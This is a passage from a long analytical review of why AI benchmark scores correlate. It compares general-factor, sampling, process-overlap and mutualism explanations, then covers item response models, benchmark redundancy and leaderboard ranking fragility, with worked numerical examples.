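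In a factor analysis of ten such benchmarks, a single factor would account for about 60% of the variance, not far below the 66% in Ilić and Gignac's data. But the expected number of skills that all ten use is 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6, and more often than not there would be none.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman, arguing that Thomson merely cut general ability into pieces. If two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the skills, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂), the product of the factor loadings √p₁ and √p₂. In the example, each benchmark has a loading of √0.6, or 0.77, which is also its correlation with the total of all 100 skills. The total therefore plays the same role in the correlations as g would.

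Tredoux is right about the correlations, but the theories predict different effects from improving a model. Improving one of the 100 skills would raise scores slightly, and only on the benchmarks that use it, while improving a single general ability would raise every score. Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how separate skills would coordinate on a problem whose steps depend on one another. That criticism is fair, because Thomson's theory just adds the skills up.

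Other critics have pointed to findings about people. According to van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck noted that some very narrow tests depend strongly on g, although such tests should draw on few skills. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to need much the same skills. In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues doubt whether these findings are robust.

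### Process overlap

Random draws don't explain why tests of the same subject tend to correlate more strongly with each other than with other tests. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, offers an explanation. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, attribute g to many separate processes, some specific to a subject and some general. The general ones mostly belong to executive attention, the control of what a person focuses on and keeps in mind. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of general processes, and that tests of one ability correlate more strongly because they also share specific processes.

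Suppose instead that the invented example has 40 general skills and 20 more for each subject, and that every benchmark uses 30 general skills and 10 from its own subject. Two mathematics benchmarks share 22.5 general and 5 mathematical skills on average, so their scores have a correlation of 27.5/40, or 0.69. A mathematics benchmark and a commonsense benchmark share only the 22.5 general skills, so their correlation is 0.56. The gap of 0.13 is close to the 0.11 that Epoch AI found between same-category and different-category pairs.

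Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities rather than a reflection of a general one. They simulated test scores from their theory without including a single general ability, and the scores still fit a model with a general factor at the top. The theory also accounts for the finding that human abilities correlate more strongly in low-ability groups. In a language model, the general processes might include following instructions or keeping track of a long text, but nobody has shown that these affect scores across tests the way executive attention does in people.

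### Mutualism

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues introduced mutualism, the theory that skills start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help one another grow. For example, better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with better water may also have more kinds of plants and animals, and biologists can explain this by interactions within the lake without assuming a hidden "lake energy".

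They adapted their equation from models of animal populations:

growth of skill i = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the skill, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much skill j helps it. The sum covers all the other skills. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In a mutualism model, skills raise one another. If there are two skills, each ends at its own limit plus M times the other's final level. With limits of 40 and 60 and an M of ⅓, they end at 67.5 and 82.5, because 40 + 82.5/3 is 67.5 and 60 + 67.5/3 is 82.5. If the limits vary independently and equally across individuals, the final levels correlate 2M/(1 + M²), which is again 0.6. With ten skills that all raise one another equally, an M of only about 0.08 gives the same correlation. Van der Maas and colleagues proved that a mutualism model with equal interactions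 and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same covariances.

Mutualism makes distinctive predictions about change. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* covers 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning about visual patterns, and those who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. The study found that mutualism described these changes better than a g theory did. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism on the grounds that it should produce weaker correlations in young children, whereas g is already stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan dispute the premise of that argument.

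### Causes peculiar to AI models

AI models vary enormously in size. Among 577 models in Ilić and Gignac's study, parameter count correlated 0.54 with the general factor. The tests had an average loading of 0.81 on that factor, so a typical test would correlate 0.54 × 0.81, or 0.44, with size. Size alone would then make two typical tests correlate 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19, compared with the 0.66 that the general factor implies. These figures probably understate the effect of scale, because parameter count is an imperfect measure of it. An effect of scale could still fit Spearman's explanation, since a larger model might have more of one general ability rather than more of many separate ones.

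Krakauer notes that language models also train on overlapping collections of internet text, which may make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism. Web text covers many subjects, such as algebra, law and cookery, so a developer who gathers more of it, or filters it better, is likely to improve a model in many subjects at once. The correlation would come from these differences in training text, because identical text couldn't explain why one model scores higher than another.

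Release date has a larger measurable effect. In Krakauer's 19 models, a straight-line trend over time explains 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. These figures correspond to correlations with date of 0.69 and 0.85, so date alone would make the two benchmarks correlate 0.58 with each other. But removing the trend from all five benchmarks lowered their average correlation only from 0.82 to 0.71. Date therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it is itself a proxy for everything that developers learned to do better over those years.

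Krakauer points out that developers optimise models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human testing lacks. If developers work on mathematics, coding and commonsense at the same time, scores on all three will rise together even if work on one doesn't improve the others.

### The deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each takes completely separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

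Differences in developers' budgets can produce the same table of correlations as a single underlying ability. Suppose developers spread their budgets evenly over ten unrelated abilities, and budget size explains 60% of the variance in each. Each ability then correlates 0.77 with budget, so any two correlate 0.6. Ten benchmarks that each load 0.77 on one ability would also correlate 0.6 with each other.

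AI systems have differed in how many tasks they can do well. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

Anthropic's models excelled as agents but not at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI considers slight evidence for the contingent world. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training material stronger evidence, but concedes that such training may also improve performance on other tasks. Only training experiments can determine how much it does so.

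If abilities correlate because of developers' choices, the correlations should change when those choices change. Krakauer looked for such changes by subtracting the first component separately within two periods. The remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.13 among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers beginning to specialise. But with seven models in each period, the 95% intervals are about 0.54 to 0.99 and −0.69 to 0.80, so the drop could be due to chance.

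Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they weren't trained on and checking whether their scores correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, so exceptions to the general pattern could look more common than they are.

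*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a research note, proposes a more statistical way to distinguish Thomson's model from a factor model. A factor model with fewer factors than tests confines the expected scores to a lower-dimensional space, such as a line if there is one factor. Thomson's model does not confine them this way if there are more skills than tests. But Spearman's theory gives each test a specific factor, which would also move scores off the line, so the proposal would work only against a version of the theory in which everything except g is noise.

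Some other observations would be more informative:

| Explanation | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Single general ability | Training raises scores on many mathematics benchmarks and leaves other subjects unchanged |
| Many sampled skills | A benchmark that needs one narrow skill correlates strongly with benchmarks in every subject |
| Process overlap | Benchmarks in different subjects correlate just as strongly when they make few demands on general processes |
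| Mutualism | Correlations are as strong early in training as at the end |
| Size and training compute | Correlations are just as high among models with equal size and compute |
| Shared training text | Correlations stay the same among models trained on deliberately different mixes of subjects |
| Release date | Correlations are just as high among models released in the same month |
| Developers improving everything at once | Scores on tasks that no developer has trained for follow general capability as closely as scores on famous benchmarks |

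Several of these explanations may be partly true. Van der Maas and colleagues combined mutualism with sampling in their 2017 model and allowed some processes, such as working memory, to be more influential than others.

### Stating the expected correlations in advance

Researchers usually collect benchmark scores first and then interpret the correlations, which makes it easy to fit almost any explanation to them. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should instead start with what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to particular tasks. Correlations can then support or contradict a claim about the ability, because the theory specifies what they should be.

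Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example. A standard theory of human abilities links it to narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence and judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree, and combine the task scores into a reasoning score. They would then test the predictions that reasoning correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

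The psychologist Denny Borsboom proposes a stricter standard, that a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because research on their inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. A nomological network requires only that scores relate to one another as predicted. Freiesleben accepts that finding these relations wouldn't prove that the ability causes the scores. Sampled skills or shared budgets could produce many of the same relations.

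Predicting first is useful because the prediction can fail. For example, when Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model failed, it showed that something was wrong with the theory behind it or with the benchmarks, but it didn't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. That is sensible for now, but researchers who always blame the benchmark will never test the theory.

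Theories developed for humans may also predict AI results poorly. In Qian and colleagues' results, scores on the emotional intelligence benchmark EQ-Bench agreed closely with scores on benchmarks of knowledge and instruction following. When benchmarks generally have strong positive correlations with each other, nearly every prediction of no correlation will fail. Predicting which correlations should be higher than others would be more useful.

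Epoch AI's index of general capability is the best practical argument for doing without a theory of why scores correlate. It reduces 39 benchmarks to one number for each model, and scores predicted from that number closely match the real ones. Someone can use the index to roughly estimate a model's score on another benchmark without knowing whether the correlation comes from a single underlying ability or from contingent causes, just as an economist can use a price index without believing that it causes prices.

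This argument works for prediction but not for claims about particular abilities. An index that gives each model one number can't show that a model is good at mathematics specifically, and if it predicts mathematics scores well, that is a reason to doubt that the category adds much. An index can also closely match the scores it was built from and still predict scores on new tasks poorly. In the contingent world, its predictions would be worst for tasks that developers haven't worked on, and users are least likely to have other scores for those tasks.

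## Models of answers to individual questions

Correlations and factor analyses start from one score for each model on each benchmark, and two benchmarks can produce the same ranking for different reasons. In this invented example, each of two mathematics benchmarks has 50 calculation questions and 50 long word problems:

| Model | First: calculation | First: word problems | First: total | Second: calculation | Second: word problems | Second: total |
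|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 45 | 55 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 45 | 65 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 75 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The models' total scores on the two benchmarks correlate perfectly, but the models differ only in calculation on the first and only in word problems on the second. Training model A in calculation alone could raise its score by up to 40 points on the first benchmark but only 10 on the second.

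The answers to single questions show where the differences come from. They can also expose faulty questions, since a question that strong models miss more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the answers of 114 models to look for such errors. But calculation and reading improve together across these three models, so it would be hard to tell the two abilities apart from single answers if the questions weren't labeled by ability. Separating them without labels would require some models that are good at one and bad at the other.

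### One ability and one difficulty

Item response theory estimates the chance that a given model answers a given item correctly. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, this chance depends only on the AI model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ − b)]

For an ability of 1 and a difficulty of 0, e^−1 is 0.37, so the chance of a correct answer is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The chance falls to 0.50 at a difficulty of 1 and to 0.12 at a difficulty of 3. The abilities and difficulties are unknown, so software searches for the values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers.

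The formula implies that if one AI model is more likely to solve item 1 than item 2, every other model is too. It also implies that, as long as every model answers the same items, the number of correct answers contains all the information that a model's answers provide about its ability. Two models with 60 correct answers each therefore get the same ability estimate, even if they solved different items. *Models*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, gives this property of the score as one reason for the Rasch model's special status.

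The two-parameter version multiplies θ − b by the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability is 1 above the item's difficulty, a discrimination of 3 gives a 95% chance of success, and a discrimination of 0.3 gives 57%.

### Several abilities

A model with several abilities gives each item a weight for each ability. With two abilities and a discrimination of 1, the formula is

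P(correct) = 1 / [1 + e^−(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)]

Suppose one AI model has an ability of 2 in calculation and 0 in reading, and another has 0 and 2. On an item of difficulty 0 that needs only calculation, their chances of answering correctly are 88% and 50%, and on one that needs only reading, the chances are reversed. A benchmark with equal numbers of both items would give the two models the same expected score. On a word problem with a weight of ½ for each ability, both have a 73% chance. In the formula, strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in the other, which is doubtful for a model that can't understand the question at all.

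In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a formula that combines a general ability affecting every item with further abilities that affect items to different degrees. Their data covered the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the formula to 55 models, gave each of the other 10 a few well-chosen items, and predicted its scores on other tasks. After 16 items, the average error over 112 tasks was less than 7 percentage points. A formula with only one ability predicted less accurately, which is evidence that the scores have more than one dimension.

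That result doesn't show that a general ability exists, because Krumdick and colleagues built one into the formula. It also doesn't show that 16 answers can predict scores on a brand-new benchmark, because the formula used estimates of item difficulty based on the 55 other models' answers to the 112 tasks.

Like factor analysis, item response models can't always distinguish two correlated abilities from one general ability and two specific ones. A good fit also doesn't show what an ability is. *Validity*, another chapter of the Stanford textbook, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a tutorial website, and the models that score best are those trained on that site. The scores are stable, and a one-ability formula might fit them well, but the ability would be memory of the solutions.

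### One shared trait or two separate ones

Desai and colleagues used the one-parameter model to test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Of the 48 benchmarks in their rank correlations, 37 had items with right and wrong answers. Desai and colleagues took each pair of these and followed the same steps:

1. They cut the larger benchmark at random to the size of the smaller one and pooled the answers.
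2. They hid 20% of the answers, spread evenly over both benchmarks.
3. They fitted one version of the model in which each AI model has a single trait for both benchmarks, and another in which it has a separate trait for each.
4. They used both versions to predict the hidden answers, and repeated the test with ten different sets of hidden answers.

They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gave a higher probability to a hidden answer that was right than to one from the same benchmark that was wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. A gain of 0.011 from separate traits means the formula puts about 11 more of every thousand such pairs in the correct order.

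| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| Two reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
| Two over-refusal | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| Two refusal | 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.022 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

Separate traits helped less with pairs that mixed reasoning and knowledge benchmarks than with pairs of reasoning benchmarks. They should have helped most with mixed pairs if reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities. The study's eight reasoning benchmarks make 28 pairs and its four knowledge benchmarks make 6. The average gain over these 34 same-category pairs was about 0.014, slightly more than the 0.011 for mixed pairs. The category labels therefore didn't help to identify which benchmarks needed separate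 traits.

Even a large difference in what two benchmarks measure adds only a little to AUC, because both versions of the formula estimate how hard each item is, and difficulty alone predicts many answers. For example, models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal, yet the gain for that pair is only 0.062. A gain of 0.011 is about a sixth of that, which is small but not zero.

However, the 0.062 could reflect one trait rather than two. A single tendency to refuse would raise refusal scores and lower over-refusal scores, and the shared version can't represent a trait with opposite effects on two benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reversed privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores to avoid this problem when comparing those benchmarks with capability benchmarks, but they don't mention reversing over-refusal scores.

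The test is also less independent of the rank correlations than it seems. The one-parameter model estimates ability from the number of correct answers, so the shared version uses each AI model's total across both benchmarks, and the separate version uses its total on each. Neither version uses information about which items within a benchmark an AI model got right, except to allow for the hidden items.

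Comparing separate traits with a shared one can miss abilities when a benchmark needs more than one. Suppose two benchmarks each consist half of calculation and half of reading. An AI system that specializes in calculation and an equally strong one that specializes in reading would have the same expected score on both benchmarks, so separate traits would predict no better than a shared one, even though there are two abilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of one trait per benchmark probably fails for some of their benchmarks.

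Separate traits can also help when there is only one ability. If the same difference in ability has a larger effect on one benchmark than on the other, a one-parameter model with a shared trait has to use one intermediate effect size for both. Small benchmarks put separate traits at a disadvantage, because each trait is estimated from half as many answers and is noisier. The study's version of MATH has only 30 items, so each benchmark in a pair with MATH supplied about 24 answers per AI model for fitting. Seven of the 28 reasoning pairs include MATH, compared with 4 of the 32 mixed pairs. The narrow intervals in the table don't account for these problems. They show how much the results vary with the choice of items, not with the choice of AI models or benchmarks.

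The extremely low gain within knowledge may be partly due to answer format. All four knowledge benchmarks are multiple choice, while half of the reasoning benchmarks require free responses.

A few pairs gave conflicting results. CALM, a benchmark of social bias, and EntityMatching, the task of matching database records, had a rank correlation of 0.57 but a gain of 0.063, as large as the gain for refusal and over-refusal. This may be because the ranking uses CALM's bias score, which compares groups of people, while the item test uses whether each answer is correct. That difference can't explain why SGBench's multiple-choice test of refusal correlates 0.51 with a synthetic reasoning benchmark but has a gain of 0.035, because both analyses use correct answers for that pair. Desai and colleagues don't treat either method as decisive in these cases.

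### BenchMIRT

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, fitted a model with several abilities to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) used the answers of 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Without any information about which benchmark was meant to measure what, the analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. These are some of their correlations with benchmark scores:

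| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest (refusal and over-refusal) | 0.46 | −0.53 |

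The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, so −0.90 is as strong a relationship as 0.90. BBQ is grouped with the reasoning benchmarks, as it was for Burnell and colleagues and for Desai and colleagues. The name "general reasoning" is Ai2's interpretation. "General ability" would fit just as well, because the benchmark with the highest correlation with that dimension is MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of academic knowledge.

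Squaring the correlations shows that the dimension accounts for 94% of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores but only 49% of the variance in MATH scores. A separate mathematical ability could explain some of the rest, but BenchMIRT couldn't have established this with only one mathematics benchmark.

BenchMIRT also found that items within the same benchmark can depend on different dimensions, which a model with a single trait per benchmark cannot represent. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. The harmful requests depend mainly on the safety dimension, and the harmless ones depend mainly on general reasoning. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, depend much less on safety than its other items do.

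Using two dimensions, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden answers. A simpler method, which assumes that a model does about as well on each item as on the whole benchmark, predicted 70%. The simpler method also ignores differences in item difficulty, so this comparison doesn't show that two abilities are better than one. A one-ability method that included difficulty might have achieved much of the same improvement. The benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT for ranking models by their performance on hidden items.

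Ai2 notes that all the AI models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), for example, covers 192 models and eight benchmarks of harmful compliance, over-refusal and truthfulness, and finds three abilities where BenchMIRT has a single safety dimension.

### Single factors in metabench and Humanity's Last Exam

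In the earlier study *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used item response models mainly to shorten benchmarks. They collected the answers of more than 5,000 AI models to six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They fitted a separate one-ability item response model to each benchmark and kept the items that best distinguished AI models at each level of ability. An item is most informative about an AI model that has an even chance of solving it, because a result that is nearly certain beforehand adds little information. The 858 items they kept, out of 28,632, still predicted the original benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points.

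They then ran a factor analysis on the six ability estimates. One factor accounted for 79.3% of the variance, with loadings from 0.771 for GSM8K to 0.966 for WinoGrande. It explains 93% of the differences in WinoGrande ability but only 59% in GSM8K ability. GSM8K's lower loading could again be due to its subject or its free-response format. Because Kipnis and colleagues had assumed one ability per benchmark, the factor analysis couldn't detect different abilities within GSM8K or MMLU.

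Many of the models were adapted from others, so the result is less precise than it would be with the same number of unrelated models. Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to testing "several batches of clones".

They also trained three small models on the items they had kept, which shows how a score can rise without a matching rise in ability. The smallest model gained 7.6 points on those items, but only 1.3 when the answer options were reordered and 2.0 on other items from the same six benchmarks, so most of its improvement was specific to the items and their layout.

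*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may dominate because all large language models first learn to predict internet text. This shared training would produce one dominant ability only if the models differed mainly in how well they learned to predict text.

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, has eight subject domains, including mathematics and chemistry. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether these are separate abilities in a Stanford course paper, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. From 29 models' answers to 428 questions, they concluded that the domains reflect a single factor. Their main evidence is an index called omega, which was 0.998 out of 1. But they calculated omega from a statistical model that already assumed one ability, and with 428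 questions it is bound to be high. Even if every question had a loading of just 0.3 on the factor, the formula would give 0.98.

The other checks are more informative. Answers to questions from the same domain were hardly more alike than answers to questions from different domains, and domain labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the three main components. However, the models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average, and some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, so 29 models may be too few to reveal real differences between domains.

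### Too few models and too many items

Item response models usually need many test-takers, but AI studies often have only a few dozen models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of estimating abilities and difficulties. They used simulated answers, so that they knew the true values, under 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve, for example because the models formed clusters.

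Models with several abilities have even more values to estimate. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two-ability and three-ability models to 15 fairly small benchmarks and checked whether repeated estimation runs agreed, using a measure called R̂ that is close to 1 when they do. Only two of the 30 fits had an R̂ as low as 1.02. For GPQA Diamond, R̂ was 1.81 with two abilities and 1.67 with three. For HumanEval, it was 1.58 with two and 1.90 with three.

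These fits can't reliably show whether GPQA Diamond or HumanEval measures more than one ability. Some of the instability might be harmless, because two runs can find the same abilities but number them differently, which raises R̂ without changing any predictions. Comparing the runs' predictions for individual answers would show whether that happened.

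## Overlap between benchmarks and its effect on rankings

When two benchmarks measure the same ability, using both helps by making the estimate of that ability less noisy. But if a leaderboard gives every benchmark equal weight, the ability also counts twice in the overall score, which is often unhelpful. A high correlation between the two benchmarks is compatible with both effects.

### Less noise or double counting

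Suppose a leaderboard averages one mathematics benchmark and one commonsense benchmark. Model A scores 80 and 50, and model B scores 60 and 75, so B leads by 67.5 to 65. The organiser then adds a second mathematics benchmark, on which each model scores the same as on the first. A now leads by 70 to 65.

In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) separated the two effects in a simulation. Each of eight abilities had its own 80-question test and counted for an eighth of the overall score. They added four more tests of one ability while keeping its weight at an eighth. Exact copies of the existing test left the error in the overall score unchanged, while tests with new questions reduced the squared error by 10%. This reduction is expected because five independent tests cut the squared error for one ability by four fifths, and that ability contributes about an eighth of the total.

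Real benchmarks can have both effects at once. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial understanding that robots need. Two benchmarks that test whether a model can point to a place in an image have a rank correlation of 0.86, and another pair, on spatial relations and visual perception, has a correlation of 0.88. When Navasardyan and Davtyan averaged each pair into a single score, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places.

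Averaging a pair of benchmarks keeps the questions from both, so it preserves the reduction in noise and changes only the pair's weight. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the new ranking is the correct one. Pointing might deserve double weight for someone building a robot that picks things up.

Much of the overlap between these 12 benchmarks reflects the models' general ability rather than something specific to each pair. The benchmarks' average correlation was 0.49, and it fell to 0.25 after Navasardyan and Davtyan controlled for general ability, which they estimated from nine other benchmarks.

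### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality estimates how many independent directions of difference a set of scores contains. It starts from the principal components of the scores and each component's share of the variance:

effective dimensionality = 1 / Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of component i. If one component has all the variance, the result is 1. If six components have a sixth each, the sum is 6 × 1/36 and the result is 6.

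The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six benchmarks: BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and IFEval. Sha and Zhao report an effective dimensionality of 1.66 for its 4,576 models. The first principal component explains 75.6% of the variance. If the other five components shared the rest equally, each would explain 4.88%. The squared shares would then sum to 0.5715 + 5 × 0.0024, or 0.583, and the effective dimensionality, which is the reciprocal of that sum, would be 1.71. The reported figure is lower because the five shares are unequal, which makes the sum larger.

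Effective dimensionality is not a count of abilities, so 1.66 doesn't mean "between one and two abilities". In the earlier invented example with two mathematics and two commonsense benchmarks, the effective dimensionality is 1.79 in the even case, where one factor explained every correlation, and 1.76 in the split case, which needed two factors. The split case gets a slightly lower number despite having two abilities because the formula doesn't distinguish a small component that reflects an ability from one that reflects noise.

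Effective dimensionality is usually too high when researchers calculate it from right and wrong answers. Suppose a single ability completely determines who solves two questions, so that the best 80% of models solve the easy one and the best 20% solve the hard one. The correlation between the answers to the two questions is only 0.25, because 60% of models solve only the easy one. The two principal components then account for 62.5% and 37.5% of the variance, which gives an effective dimensionality of 1.88 even though there is only one ability. Random slips and lucky guesses raise it further.

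Sha and Zhao simulated answers from a known number of abilities and found that effective dimensionality overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. The error was largest when there were few abilities. A tetrachoric correlation estimates the correlation between two underlying traits from answers marked only right or wrong. In the example above, it would be 1. Using tetrachoric correlations roughly halved the estimates of effective dimensionality for real benchmarks.

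Sha and Zhao therefore treat effective dimensionality as an upper bound, though not a strict one. For example, two real abilities with shares of 90% and 10% would give an effective dimensionality of only 1.22.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calculated the same measure for 49 models on a much broader set of 31 benchmarks, including tests of agents, writing and images. The result was 7.1, far below 31, even though Wang replaced missing scores with averages, which weakens correlations and so probably inflates the result. Wang describes the figure as only indicative.

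### Labels compared with measured overlap

Sha and Zhao applied the measure to 22 benchmarks and suites. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the two benchmarks that overlapped most were BBH and MMLU-Pro, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. BBH is usually labeled a reasoning benchmark and MMLU-Pro a knowledge benchmark, so this fits Desai and colleagues' failure to separate those two categories. Across seven subgroups of models, the correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 and was lowest among models with at least 30 billion parameters. If scores follow bell curves, the two benchmarks rank roughly 9% of pairs of models in opposite orders at a correlation of 0.96, and roughly 15% at 0.88.

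Category labels within a single benchmark were an equally poor guide to how much its parts overlap:

| Benchmark | Labels | Effective dimensionality | Further analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 14 academic subjects | 1.1 from subject scores, 6.8 from single answers | Subjects correlate 0.95 on average |
| BFCL | 20 categories | 1.5 from single answers | Seven groups of categories |
| BigCodeBench | One, practical coding | 28.9 from single answers | About eight components exceed chance |

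Models that do well in one MMLU-Pro subject do well in all of them, and scores in mathematics and physics correlate at 0.99. Sha and Zhao conclude that the 14 subjects measure one ability, which they call general knowledge retrieval. The scores support treating the subjects as one when ranking these models, but they don't support calling the ability knowledge retrieval, since many of the mathematics and physics questions require calculation. The figure from single answers is higher partly because of the inflation described above. Abilities that cut across subjects could also raise it, and averaging scores by subject would hide those abilities.

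BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether models can use software tools by writing correct commands. Sha and Zhao sorted its 20 categories into seven groups by how strongly they correlated across 109 models. Simple commands in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into one group, with correlations of up to 0.84, and six categories that involve several tools fell into another. The number of groups depends on the similarity cutoff, so it is not a count of abilities. Parallel analysis of individual answers kept three components, the first of which explained 81% of the variance.

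BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks and by far the highest effective dimensionality of the 22 benchmarks. Sha and Zhao compared its components with those of shuffled answers, much as in parallel analysis, to see how much of this dimensionality was real. Only eight components exceeded the 95% threshold, the eighth by just 3%. They then split the 153 models in half 50 times and compared the components from the two halves. The correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 from the third onward. Sha and Zhao count two or three components as reproducible, but these figures support the first clearly and the second only moderately.

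BigCodeBench's variety doesn't seem to come from the range of subjects it covers. A hundred tasks that all used pandas, a data-handling library, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with 19 for a hundred tasks spread over seven libraries. Sha and Zhao suggest that the tasks differ in their underlying logic, but they didn't measure that directly. The features they did measure, such as shared libraries and solution length, explained only about 11% of the variation in how strongly tasks correlated with each other.

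### How fragile the rankings are

The Open LLM Leaderboard gives its six benchmarks equal weight. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible division equally likely, and a model other than the equal-weight leader came first in 38% of them. Twenty-three models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed fairly close to equal, and in 63% when a few benchmarks usually had most of the weight. The equal-weight leader ranked only 441st of 4,576 models on MATH. That is within the top tenth, but someone choosing a model for mathematics would do better to look at the MATH scores.

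The leader changes with the weights because the benchmarks partly disagree and the best models have similar averages. Sha and Zhao attribute this fragility to redundancy, but that can't be the whole explanation, since no set of weights could change the leader if all six benchmarks ranked the models identically. Redundancy does skew the equal-weight average, because BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the models in nearly the same order and together get a third of the weight.

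Removing MMLU-Pro left about 97% of pairs of models in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.946). Nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

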